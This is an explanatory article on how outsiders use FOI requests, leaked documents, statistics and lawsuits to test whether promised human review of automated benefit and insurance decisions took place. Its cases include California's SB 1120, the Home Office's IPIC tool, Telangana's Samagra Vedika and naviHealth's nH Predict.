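# How outsiders show that promised human review of automated decisions did not take place

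## What was promised and what counts as a human weighing a case

Welfare agencies and health insurers use software to sort, score and sometimes decide claims. Many also promise that a person reviews each case, or at least each refusal. The promise addresses the worry that a program will refuse someone money or treatment for reasons that do not fit their case, and that nobody will be in a position to notice. Journalists, ombudsmen, campaigners and people suing over their own cases have tried to find out whether the promised reviews took place.

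The operator (the agency or company that uses the automated system and answers for its decisions) holds the records, and outsiders almost never get to watch the reviewer, the employee who is said to check or decide the case. So outsiders infer what happened from letters, staffing figures, logs, statistics, sworn testimony and occasionally the program's code. Some of this evidence can show that nobody could have considered a given case. Evidence that somebody did consider it is much harder to find, partly because it is hard to say what such evidence would look like.

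### An ordinary denial letter

Suppose a 79-year-old American woman breaks her hip, and her hospital doctor asks her insurer to pay for three weeks in a rehabilitation facility. The insurer requires prior authorization, which means that patients or their medical team must seek its approval before going ahead with treatment (Sausser, 2026, *Insurers hedge on Trump-backed pledge to improve denials process*). She has a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run form of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans. UnitedHealth Group alone covers nearly 10 million older people through such plans, according to its chief executive (Hemsley, 2026, *Testimony of Stephen J. Hemsley*).

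Four days later a letter arrives. It says that the stay does not meet the plan's criteria for medical necessity, that therapy at home would be enough, and that she has a right to appeal. It ends with the name of a medical director, who is a doctor.

The woman is invented, but denials are common. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) cites a January 2026 poll in which a third of insured adults said that, in the past two years, an insurer had refused to cover something their doctor prescribed.

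The medical director's signature establishes who answers for the decision, but not whether he considered her case. He might have read the hospital notes for twenty minutes and concluded that she would manage at home. He might have seen a single screen on which software recommended denial, and pressed a button. Or he might have approved this denial along with sixty others in one action, a practice known as batch approval. The insurer could have sent the same letter in each case, so the patient cannot tell which happened. An appeal might reveal it, but according to Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, which describes work by the health-law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues, confusing explanation letters discourage people from appealing.

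### Turning a promise into a claim that evidence can refute

A promise of human review may be a contract term, a statutory duty, or a public statement to legislators, reporters or investors. Public statements tend to be the loosest. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a lawsuit over care that Medicare Advantage members lost, the contractual promise was in the insurer's plan documents, which assigned coverage decisions to clinical staff and physicians.

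A promise such as "a doctor reviews every denial" is almost impossible to disprove, because almost anything can pass for a review. It becomes testable once it specifies who reviews which cases, what information they have, and what power they have to change the decision. If the promise leaves one of these open, the operator can claim to have complied on that point.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) is specific enough to break down in this way. Doctors' lobbying and journalism both contributed to it. The California Medical Association sponsored the bill, and when it cleared a committee in April 2024, the association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) cited recent news reports about health plans' algorithms. Josh Becker, the senator who introduced the bill, said in a statement from his office that AI "should not be the final say" on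 a patient's care. The governor approved the bill in September 2024.

Under SB 1120, software may approve care but may not "deny, delay, or modify" it on grounds of medical necessity, and it must not "supplant" the decisions of health professionals. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

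The promise therefore covers who reviews, which decisions they review, what they consider and what power they have, and an outsider can list the facts that would contradict each part. Examples are a reviewer with no competence in rehabilitation medicine, a log in which the denial comes before anyone opened the patient's record, a review screen that omitted the treating doctor's recommendation, and a system with no option to approve what the software had marked for refusal.

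The bill is much weaker on how thorough the review must be. It sets no minimum review time, only maximums of five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, so any time pressure is towards speed. It also does not define "considering". The California Department of Insurance's guidance of May 2025, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management*, restates who may decide but adds nothing on how closely that person must look at a case. PYMNTS reported that many state bills likewise require a human sign-off on AI-generated decisions but are vague about the depth of review, which makes them hard to enforce. The text of California's bill alone does not settle whether a reviewer who spent forty seconds on the hip-fracture file broke the law.

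The bill bars the software from denying care, but an earlier passage lists the information on which the software must base "its determination". The legislature evidently expected that a program would often reach a conclusion about the patient before the clinician did.

SB 1120 may be useful to outsiders mainly for its smaller provisions. A written denial sent to a doctor must include the name of the professional responsible and a direct telephone number, so the doctor can call and ask what the reviewer read. Insurers must disclose their written review policies to any member of the public who asks, and the policies must cover the use and oversight of the software. State regulators may inspect the tools and impose penalties. But the law does not cover everyone with insurance in California, because states cannot regulate self-insured employer plans, as the law professor Daniel Schwarcz pointed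 out to PYMNTS.

### "AI does not deny care"

Insurers made the best-known public version of the promise in 2026. On 22 January two committees of the House of Representatives questioned the heads of five companies, which the House Ways and Means Committee's *Full Committee Hearing with Health Insurance CEOs* (2026) lists as UnitedHealth Group, CVS Health (which owns the insurer Aetna), Elevance Health, The Cigna Group and Ascendiun. Representative Mike Thompson told them that many of their companies used algorithms to deny care without a physician's input, and asked what they were doing about it. All five answered that their companies do not use AI for prior authorization denials, according to *Health Insurance CEOs Grilled in Congress* (2026), a digest by the American College of Gastroenterology (ACG), a doctors' society. The digest paraphrases the five answers in one line, and the society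 has a stake in the argument, so it is not strong evidence of their exact wording. Thompson replied that doctors and hospitals were telling him something different. Representative Robin Kelly, who also questioned UnitedHealth's chief executive, complained in a press release that he could not answer her "basic question of who determines health insurance denials". InsuranceNewsNet's *Health Insurance CEO Can't Commit to Safe AI Practices in Congressional Hearing* carries only her account of the exchange.

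The companies' written commitments were vaguer. In *Written Testimony of David Cordani*, Cordani (2026), speaking for Cigna, listed "ensuring appropriate medical reviews for denials" among the steps the industry had agreed with the Trump administration. The word "appropriate" could cover nearly anything. The commitment was part of a voluntary pledge made in June 2025. Sausser found that a year later, some of the insurers that had signed it said they would not carry out all of it.

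The industry's trade association, AHIP, has offered a fuller wording. Becker's *How payers are 'embracing AI's benefits'* reports AHIP's position that insurers do not use AI to deny requests automatically "based solely on algorithmic decision-making", and that a licensed clinician reviews the request when clinical factors contribute to a denial. The word "solely" leaves room for a denial that rests almost entirely on a program's output, as long as a person was involved at some point. The promise of clinician review does not cover denials on other grounds, such as a missing form or a service that the policy excludes. AHIP says who the reviewer is and roughly which cases are reviewed, but not what the reviewer reads or whether the reviewer is free to disagree.

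In July 2026 UnitedHealth's finance chief, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* reports his statement along with similar ones from Cigna and Aetna. On the same quarterly results call, Hemsley described AI as the "operating infrastructure of the future", and every prior authorization UnitedHealth reviews now runs through AI, according to PYMNTS's *UnitedHealth Says AI Now Runs Every Function of Its Business* (2026).

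Both statements can be true. Stacie Sutter, an executive at Ensemble Health Partners, told TechTarget that the insurers are technically correct that the software does not deny requests. But it chooses which requests to approve immediately and which to send to a clinician, and it affects the state in which a case reaches that clinician. "Technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway," she said. According to Sutter, physicians used to check random samples of approved requests, but now they examine cases that a program has already flagged as doubtful. She added that she was not accusing the physicians of bias.

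Ensemble handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so Sutter speaks for the side that loses money when insurers refuse to pay, and she offered no figures for how routing changes denial rates. Still, routing could bias reviewers even if everyone acts in good faith. If a program clears the easy requests and forwards the rest, reviewers never see the easy ones and may come to suspect a request simply because it reached them. Sutter's proposed remedy would be a way to find out whether this happens. Insurers would publish approval, denial and overturn rates by type of service, separately for requests that software routed to clinicians and those it did not.

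The statement that AI never denies care is consistent with the routing reply, but it rules out little. A Washington state law in force since June 2026 tries to get more information by requiring insurers to tell the state insurance commissioner what share of their prior authorization denials involved AI, as PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* describes. The answers will depend heavily on how insurers interpret "involved". An insurer that runs every request through AI could defend an answer of 100 per cent, or one close to zero if it counted only denials that the software itself issued.

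### Five questions

Considering a case happens in someone's head, and no record captures it directly. Outsiders can break it into parts that do leave traces.

1. Did a person see the case? This is the minimum, and access logs may settle it. Batch approval usually means that the answer is no, whatever name is on the letter.

2. What information did they have? A reviewer who saw a risk score and a diagnosis code could not have weighed the individual circumstances that SB 1120 requires a reviewer to consider. The American Medical Association, or AMA, has called on insurers to require a human examination of patient records before any denial. An outsider can test for that more easily than for "appropriate review", because either someone opened the records or nobody did.

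3. How long did they take? Operators sometimes log this review time; otherwise outsiders calculate it by dividing reviewers' hours by the number of cases. The result is lopsided as evidence. A few seconds is too short to read a medical history, so a very low figure can rule out real consideration, at least for a typical case. A long review time proves little, since the file may have been open on a screen while the reviewer was at lunch.

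4. Could they decide otherwise? Sometimes the software gives no way to change the result. More often a reviewer may depart from the recommendation (an override) but has to write a justification, get a supervisor's approval or risk missing a target. Formal permission is easy for an operator to document. Finding out what happens to staff who use it takes internal documents or people willing to talk.

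5. Did their judgement affect the outcome? If the decisions would have been the same with no reviewer in the building, the review did no work as a safeguard, however conscientious the staff were. Answering this takes many cases, because a single file cannot reveal what would have happened without the reviewer.

A claim of human review can fail if the reviewer had too little access, information, time or power, and a shortfall in any one of these can be enough. Having enough of all four makes real consideration possible but does not show that it happened, because a reviewer with the full record, half an hour and complete freedom may still have skimmed the summary and agreed with the automated decision.

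Showing that a decision was wrong does not answer any of the five questions. Mello and her colleagues note that human reviewers also make frequent errors, and that insurers overturn 82 per cent of the prior authorization denials that people appeal in Medicare Advantage. That rate suggests an alarming number of bad first decisions, but careless doctors could have made them as easily as a program.

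### Nominal review, full automation and honest agreement

In nominal review, a person formally approves an outcome without weighing the case. Most investigators suspect that this is what happened, but two other arrangements can look similar from outside.

In openly full automation, the operator makes no claim that a person decides. Much prior authorization now works this way when the request is approved. More than half of the requests that Cigna receives electronically get a decision within minutes, according to Cordani, and AHIP's members want at least 80 per cent of electronic approvals to happen in real time by 2027. The promises of human review cover refusals, so an outsider who proves that a machine approved a request has not shown that anyone broke one. People may still object to full automation on other grounds, and European law treats some fully automated decisions as a separate category.

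If the software is good, careful reviewers will confirm nearly everything it recommends, and their statistics will look like those of people who click without reading. Suppose software recommends denial in 1,000 cases and reviewers change 10 of them, an override rate of 1 per cent. If only those 10 recommendations were wrong, the reviewers caught every error. If 200 were wrong, they caught at most 5 per cent of the errors, and the review was seriously deficient. Because the override rate is the same in both cases, somebody has to establish independently how many of the recommendations were wrong, which usually means re-examining a sample of files that only the operator holds.

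When critics cite only a low override rate, the operator can therefore reasonably reply that its reviewers agree with the system because the system is right. This is a factual claim, and the operator usually has the records to support it.

### Who can find out

What an outsider can learn depends heavily on what the law lets them demand. The table lists typical limits, which vary between countries.

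| Outsider | What they can obtain | Where they get stuck | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Whatever staff, former staff and other sources will hand over | No power to compel an answer | Internal documents and staff accounts; workload calculation (reviewers' hours divided by cases closed) |
| Campaigner | Records of public bodies, under freedom of information laws | Those laws seldom cover private insurers, and agencies withhold or redact | Records requests (asking for contracts, manuals and counts); statistical tests (comparing final decisions with the software's recommendations) |
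| Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints, mostly against public bodies | Files, and answers from staff | Can usually recommend but not order | Inquiry (following a decision through the agency step by step) |
| Litigant | Documents and sworn answers, through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which a court can force a party to produce them | Cost, delay, and early dismissal of the case | Compelled disclosure; code reading (checking what the program allows a reviewer to do) |

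A campaigner can ask a public body like the welfare agency for its reviewers' manual and may well get it, but a private insurer's manual may come out only through a leak, a lawsuit or a demand from a regulator or legislator.

These outsiders also build on one another's work. The news outlet STAT investigated Medicare Advantage insurers that used technology to cut short elderly patients' stays in nursing facilities. Its reporting prompted a Senate subcommittee to examine 280,000 pages of company documents, which Senator Richard Blumenthal had requested in 2023. The subcommittee concluded that UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS had relied on AI and other predictive tools to deny rehabilitative care at especially high rates, according to a news report in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). High denial rates do not show whether a doctor read the files. In July 2026 Blumenthal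 and Senator Josh Hawley asked the same three companies, which together hold about 60 per cent of the Medicare Advantage market, for their records since January 2023 on the use of algorithms to determine medical necessity.

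## Asking public bodies for their records

Many countries have freedom of information laws that let ordinary people request records from public bodies. The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 entitles anyone to know whether a public authority holds the information they describe, and to receive it unless an exemption applies. Requesters need not give a reason, and the authority normally has 20 working days to answer. The United States and India have similar laws, though their appeals work differently.

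Public records laws cover recorded information and do not require officials to justify their decisions or create new documents. "Does a person consider every case?" is therefore a poor request, because a press officer can answer it by repeating the promise of human review. Requests work better when they name records whose contents would differ between an agency with real review and one with nominal review.

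### What to ask for

| Record | What it may reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (the operator's own analysis of a system's risks to people) | Who decides, according to the operator, and at what point | Officials may write it before anyone uses the system |
| Staff manual and training slides | What reviewers must read, and what they must do in order to disagree | Staff may not follow them |
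| Screenshots of the review screen | What information reviewers get, and whether they have a way to reject | The body may black out parts |
| Override counts | How often reviewers depart from a recommendation | Good software would also produce a low count |
| Staffing figures | How many hours reviewers have for the caseload | Reviewers may have other duties |
| Time logs | Review time, case by case | A file can be open while nobody reads it |

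The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is usually the best record to request first. UK data protection law requires an organisation to carry one out before it processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The DPIA has to describe the processing, so the organisation will normally have had to write down what the software does and what is left to staff.

Suppose a council uses software that recommends suspending some housing benefit claims, and says that an officer checks each one. A usable request might read:

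> Please send me the latest data protection impact assessment for this software, the current guidance and training slides for officers who act on its recommendations, and a blank copy of each screen on which they accept or reject one. For each month from January 2025 to June 2026, please also give the number of recommendations the software made, the number that officers rejected, and the number of full-time-equivalent officers who did this work.

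Asking for blank copies of the screens reviewers use avoids the exemption for personal information. The request covers both the number of recommendations the system made and the number reviewers rejected, because 40 rejections could come from 400 recommendations or from 40,000. Such counts have become public for Poland's job centres. The monthly breakdown may show a change in these counts when a new target was introduced or a backlog built up.

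The request leaves out time logs because the council might have to extract them from thousands of files, and it can refuse the whole request if the cost exceeds the legal limit. The logs are better requested separately, more than 60 working days later, because a body can add up the costs of similar requests that arrive within that period. Source code also needs its own request, and getting it usually involves a longer dispute.

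In October 2023 someone asked the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, for the latest data protection impact assessment (DPIA) on the "business rules" of an immigration tool, according to a decision notice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's freedom of information regulator. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, asked for three kinds of record about an AI pilot in Medicare: agreements with the software vendors, records of "any tests for accuracy, bias, or hallucinations", and records of any audits, monitoring or evaluation. Asking for records of "any" tests is useful because, if nobody ran one, the agency has to admit that it has no such records.

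### Refusals and appeals

When a UK body refuses a request, the requester first asks it for an internal review and can then complain to the ICO, which issues a decision notice. Either side can appeal against the notice to the First-tier Tribunal, and from there to the Upper Tribunal on a point of law.

Cost is the most likely obstacle to obtaining the most useful figures. A government department can refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours of staff time, and a council can refuse one that would take more than 18. Override counts and review times may be stored in individual case files, so a high estimate is plausible. Wyeth (2026), in *Under the microscope*, describes a decision notice in which the ICO reminded public authorities that they need solid evidence before they refuse on cost. That request, to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), did not concern software, but the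 rule applies generally. A requester can ask how the body arrived at its estimate and whether it tested the estimate on a sample.

Agencies that look for fraud or illegal immigration tend to argue that disclosure would help people cheat. This argument has succeeded against requests for the criteria that the software applies. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, requested the criteria a Home Office triage process uses to identify suspected sham marriages. The department released two and withheld the rest, according to a summary of an earlier stage of the case on the legal database Casemine. In the Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), the judge rejected the charity's arguments that the lower tribunal had upheld the refusal on too little evidence, reasoned irrationally or given inadequate reasons. The ICO later cited the similarity between marriage referrals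 and other immigration triage in accepting that the same exemption covered the business rules.

The argument that disclosure would help fraudsters is much weaker against requests about the reviewers. A couple planning a sham marriage would gain a lot from knowing the criteria, but hardly anything from knowing how many recommendations officials rejected in a given month. An agency could still reply that fraudsters would benefit from knowing which checks nobody carries out, but that reply would be hard to reconcile with its promise to check every case.

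Departments can also withhold material about the formulation of policy without showing that disclosure would do harm, although they must still weigh the public interest. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO upheld the refusal to release an evaluation of pilot tests of AI tools for processing asylum applications, accepting both this exemption and another for information received in confidence. By then, some of the Home Office's asylum tools were past the pilot stage. In a written answer to Parliament in April, *Asylum* (2026), the minister Mike Tapp said that a tool for searching asylum policy was in full use and that one for summarising cases was due to follow that month. He could not confirm that the department would publish a DPIA for either.

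The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) judges a refusal by the circumstances when the public body dealt with the request, so a later roll-out of the system doesn't necessarily make the refusal wrong. A new request after the roll-out may have a better chance, because the body will find it harder to argue that it is still forming the policy.

Getting records this way takes time, and the queue is getting longer. The minister Ian Murray reported in a written answer of March 2026 that freedom of information cases submitted to the ICO had risen by more than 30 per cent since April 2025 (*Information Commissioner's Office*, 2026). Central government bodies received 20,592 requests in the first quarter of 2026, 10 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). Both can be true because the ICO also handles complaints about councils, police forces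 and hospitals. The ICO has become more willing to use its powers, and Local Government Lawyer reports that it has issued 24 enforcement notices under the Act since 2022. But if a requester has to appeal, staff may well have stopped using a manual by the time it is released.

### Refusing to say whether software was involved

A public body can sometimes refuse to say whether it holds the requested information. Requesters then cannot even establish that there is an automated system whose recommendations someone should be reviewing.

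HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, gave this response to Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in claims for research and development tax relief, which companies can claim for money they spend on innovation. *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (Craggs, 2025) reports that he suspected HMRC was using AI to reject claims because its rejection letters were very uniform and shared patterns of wording. In December 2023 he sent HMRC a detailed request about its compliance team's use of large language models such as ChatGPT.

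HMRC at first confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it because, it said, disclosure would prejudice the assessment or collection of tax. It kept to this position after an internal review in May 2024. During the ICO's investigation, HMRC told the regulator that it now wished to neither confirm nor deny that it held any such information. The ICO sided with HMRC in November 2024.

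Elsbury appealed and represented himself, and the ICO sent nobody to the hearing. In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal allowed his appeal and gave HMRC 35 working days to comply. The tribunal found that the ICO had given too much weight to "unsubstantiated and unevidenced" risks of fraud and too little to the benefits of transparency, as the law firm Ropes & Gray's *When tax meets automation* recounts. The tribunal called HMRC's change of position "untenable" and "beyond uncomfortable".

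HMRC's mistake was partly tactical, because it could not plausibly withdraw its admission that it held information. A body that refused from the start to confirm or deny holding information would not have this problem. First-tier Tribunal decisions also do not bind later panels. Still, the criticism of HMRC for citing fraud risks without evidence would apply to any agency that did the same.

Twenty months after his request, Elsbury had won an order about what HMRC must disclose, but the order did not prove how HMRC had treated any claim. Uniform letters are weak evidence of AI because caseworkers using a standard template also produce them. Even if HMRC's team had used a language model, a caseworker might have studied each claim and used the model only for drafting, while caseworkers without one might still have rejected claims without reading them.

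### IPIC and the cost of disagreeing

Privacy International, a British campaign group, got much further with the Home Office, though it took a year of requests and a complaint to the ICO. The requests concerned Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that automatically picks out migrants and recommends them for particular decisions or enforcement action. An official is supposed to decide whether to follow each recommendation.

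Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that the released training materials refer to recommendations about the EU Settlement Scheme (which lets EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit stay), bail conditions and deportations. The Home Office still would not say which decisions the tool covers, and argued that migrants would submit false information to "game" it. Privacy International replied that knowing what kinds of recommendation a tool makes doesn't show how it arrives at them.

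The papers revealed more about the officials' side of the process. Officials must explain a decision to reject a recommendation, but not a decision to accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Both rules favour accepting the software's recommendations.

Having to explain each disagreement could discourage officials from disagreeing. In a hypothetical case where an official has six minutes for each recommendation and needs three more to write an explanation, disagreeing takes 50% longer than agreeing. Over a day with dozens of cases, an official who often disagrees would fall behind colleagues who do not. Privacy International asks what would stop officials with harsh targets and backlogs from "rubberstamping" recommendations.

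The Home Office could defend the rule on the grounds that a written reason lets supervisors check whether an official was sensible to depart from a standard recommendation, but the same argument would justify requiring a reason for accepting one. A department worried about nominal review might well require more of officials who accept, for example by making them name the fact in the file that persuaded them.

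The papers show that officials may reject a recommendation, but that doing so takes more work than accepting it. They do not show how often officials accepted recommendations for that reason, or whether officials looked beyond the tool's own summary. The group points out that the Home Office has listed thousands of people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. An official who checks a recommendation only against the data that produced it will not catch these errors.

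A follow-up request for the explanations that officials must give for every rejection could narrow the gap. The Home Office presumably stores them, so it would find it hard to claim that it has no record of how many there are. Their text, with names removed, would be more informative than the count, because it would reveal whether officials ever cite something that was not on the screen. Privacy International instead took its findings to the regulator, the ICO, in August 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* concerns the processing of migrants' data by IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review electronic monitoring.

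### The DWP's fairness analysis

The DWP uses machine-learning models to pick out claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, that staff should check for fraud. It has defended the models with a similar assurance, saying that a member of staff always makes the final decision.

In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal fairness analysis that the DWP had released under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials had found that the model for advance payments wrongly selected claimants from some groups more often than others, and that the difference was statistically significant. They had not yet tested for bias by race, sex, sexual orientation or religion.

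The DWP relied on its staff to catch the model's errors, but the released analysis examined only which people the software sent to them. It cannot show how long staff spent on a flagged claim, what they read, or how readily they cleared it.

Even excellent reviewers would not fully address the finding. A claimant the model wrongly flags may still have to wait for money or produce extra documents before an official clears the claim. Reviewers who handle one flagged claim at a time also cannot see that the model flags some groups too often.

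### WISeR's contracts and complaints

A freedom of information request can cover a private company's review methods when a public body hires the company. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, started a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It introduced prior authorization for certain services in six states for people in Original Medicare, the part run by the government rather than private plans. Six technology companies use AI to help assess the authorization requests.

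CMS promised that a licensed clinician would sign off before any request is formally denied, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. This is weaker than California's legal requirement of "reviewing and considering," since a clinician can sign off on a denial without doing either.

EFF sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) on 29 January and asked for a fee waiver and expedited processing. American requesters can sue without going through a regulator if an agency fails to answer in time. EFF did so in March with its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026). The lawsuit produced about 1,000 pages, which EFF has published. They include the agreements with the six companies, internal status reports and complaints from doctors and other providers.

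According to EFF, the documents show widespread delays and denials of care, "operational chaos" and reports of patient harm. EFF campaigns against this kind of programme, and providers lose income when a request fails, so neither is neutral. The complaints are better evidence of delay, which providers observe directly, than of how a company's clinician reached a decision. A doctor waiting for an answer doesn't know, for example, whether anyone opened her patient's scan.

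The agreements may be more useful on human review. They include requirements for the companies, the payment structure and oversight arrangements, according to EFF's page on the case. A reader can check them for what CMS requires of the clinician beyond a signature, whether the companies have to log the review, and whether anyone at CMS checks the log. If a contract requires only a signature, a company can comply with nominal review. The payment terms also matter, because a company that earns more when it refuses care has a motive to make refusing easy for its clinicians. Although a contract can't show what the clinicians did, a requester can use it to identify which logs to ask for next.

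### Samagra Vedika and the missing field checks

Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi (2024) reported in *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in Telangana* that Telangana, a state in southern India, used an algorithm called Samagra Vedika to build "360-degree profiles" of its citizens and decide whether they qualified for welfare. The human check at issue was a field check, in which an official visits a household to verify its circumstances.

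The Indian state of Telangana cancelled more than 1.9 million ration cards, which entitle poor families to subsidised food. India's Supreme Court heard that the state had done so without notice, a hearing or field surveys of the families' living conditions, according to The Hindu's *Supreme Court slams Telangana for 'en masse' cancellation*. The judges noted that the state had taken 17 parameters into account, and in April 2022 they ordered it to verify all the cancelled cards in the field, as The News Minute's *Should be cautious, SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards* reports.

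Right-to-information requests played a smaller part. S.Q. Masood, the privacy activist behind the Supreme Court case, filed one with the state's information technology department about related software. The request produced an invoice from Posidex Technologies, the company that developed Samagra Vedika, and revealed that in 2019 Posidex had worked on a system for verifying pensioners, according to The Reporters' Collective's *ECI gave access to voter data to state govt, pvt companies*. An invoice can show who built a system and what the state paid for, but not what officials did before they cancelled a card.

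Amnesty International tried to go further with a technical audit of Samagra Vedika, but could not complete it because it could not get access to the software (Amnesty International, 2024). In Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024), David Nolan argues that buying such systems from private companies makes it harder for campaigners and journalists to investigate them. Posidex did not respond to the reporters' queries either.

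The better evidence came from people who had lost their cards. An investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center found that Maher Bee lost access to subsidised grain because the algorithm had wrongly tagged her family as owning a car. She and at least four other women went to the state's High Court. In November 2023 the court found two of the petitioners eligible for food, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, but they still had to wait for the state to issue new cards. A visit to the house would usually show whether a family has a car, so a mistake like this suggests that nobody went, though a careless official might have visited and confirmed the record anyway.

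When reporters asked the IT department detailed questions, its principal secretary, Jayesh Ranjan, did not defend the field checks. He said in-person verification had depended on officials' discretion, was "opaque and misused" and had led to corruption, and that Samagra Vedika was transparent and accountable. He may well have been right about the old system, since discretion lets officials demand bribes, but he treats the loss of human judgement as an improvement. By January 2024 the state was using the same technology to issue new ration cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

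### When the body holds no record

"We do not hold this information" can be the most informative reply a requester gets when testing whether promised human review took place. If a department says that staff check every recommendation but holds no record of how many they changed or how long the checks took, and no audit of their decisions, it has no obvious way of knowing whether the checks work.

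When a public body replies that it does not hold a record, a requester should ask whether the search included the software company, because in UK law a body also holds information that a contractor keeps on its behalf. "Not held" is different from "too expensive to find", and officials do not always distinguish between them. If the number of rejections has to be counted from 50,000 separate files, the department still holds it, but may be able to refuse the request on cost. The regulator does not need to be certain that information is not held. In the sham-marriage case, the Commissioner was satisfied only "on the balance of probabilities" that the Home Office held no analysis of equality impacts beyond the assessment it had already released.

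How much a missing record proves depends on whether the review would have produced one. An official can read a file attentively and leave no trace, so missing time logs are weak evidence about any single decision. But an official who visits a household to inspect it normally files a report. If Telangana had replied that it had no inspection reports for the cancelled cards, that would have been close to proof that nobody had visited, and far more informative than an invoice.

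Even a complete release would not show what happened in an individual case, because the exemption for personal information keeps other people's files closed. In the UK, however, people can make a subject access request for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, which may include an access log. If the log shows that nobody opened the file before the refusal, it could establish that no one reviewed that person's case, provided that the system recorded every opening.

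## Internal documents and accounts from staff

Freedom of information laws seldom cover private insurers, so much of what outsiders know about insurers' instructions to reviewers came from employees who talked to reporters or handed over documents. This material is most useful for showing what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the software.

The most useful documents are usually those that managers wrote for staff. Work instructions and training scripts set out what a reviewer must collect and how to answer objections. Performance targets show which outcomes the operator rewards, and dashboards that compare staff with their targets suggest whether managers paid attention to those targets. Emails and chat messages are messier, but they can concern an actual case, and they sometimes record a reviewer's disagreement, written when nobody expected an outsider to read it.

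### nH Predict and the people around it

The fullest investigation of this kind began when an employee of a small nursing home tipped off STAT, according to the Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*. Between March and December 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman published four stories about naviHealth, a company that manages rehabilitation after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage insurers. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, also had Humana and several regional plans as clients. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints all four stories.

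naviHealth's forecasting tool, nH Predict, starts with a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist. The coordinator types in the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers a series of prompts. Does he have trouble eating with a spoon? Can he read a newspaper? How much help does he need to reach the toilet? The software looks for similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and forecasts the hours of therapy, the length of stay and the discharge date. For one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it produced a figure of 17 days within minutes.

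The forecast describes how long similar people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that some patients leave a nursing home because they can't pay or have poor insurance. Patients who are sicker than average for the group also tend to need more days than forecast.

After the tool produces its forecast, the coordinator gathers the medical records and either presses for more days or recommends that payment stop. A medical director makes the final decision. As described, this process fits the promise of human review. naviHealth told STAT that the tool was only a guide to help inform providers and families about the care a patient might need, and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

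Frances Walter's case fits that description poorly. She was 85 and had a shattered shoulder. nH Predict forecast that she would need 16.6 days of care, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, though she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the forecast when asserting that she had recovered enough to lose coverage. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". But this happened in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and the insurer was Security Health Plan.

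### The 1 per cent target

In 2022 naviHealth's target for its coordinators was to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days that nH Predict had forecast, although UnitedHealth calls the forecast a guide. For 2023 naviHealth narrowed the target to less than 1 per cent. STAT found the 2023 figure in a document listing one coordinator's goals and in a presentation to a larger group. The presentation also included a month-by-month record of coordinators' results.

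Retellings, including AHCJ's *STAT's "Denied by AI" series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), tend to leave out that naviHealth calculated the target across all of a coordinator's patients. If the software forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. One patient with an infection could therefore stay five extra days if the others left a total of four days early. The total also included patients who soon went back to hospital, so a coordinator whose patient went back three days into a ten-day forecast would apparently gain seven days to use for others.

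Even with an unbiased forecast, a coordinator could easily miss this target by chance. Suppose a coordinator has 500 patients a year, the average forecast is 17 days, and actual stays typically differ from the forecast by about ten days in either direction. The coordinator's total would be more than 1 per cent too high in about one year in three. Across 100,000 patients, chance would almost never produce such a gap.

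A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1 per cent figure rested on company-wide data. A margin that narrow is reasonable for a whole company, but if it were a goal for one coordinator, meeting it would depend largely on luck unless they brought patients' stays into line with the forecast.

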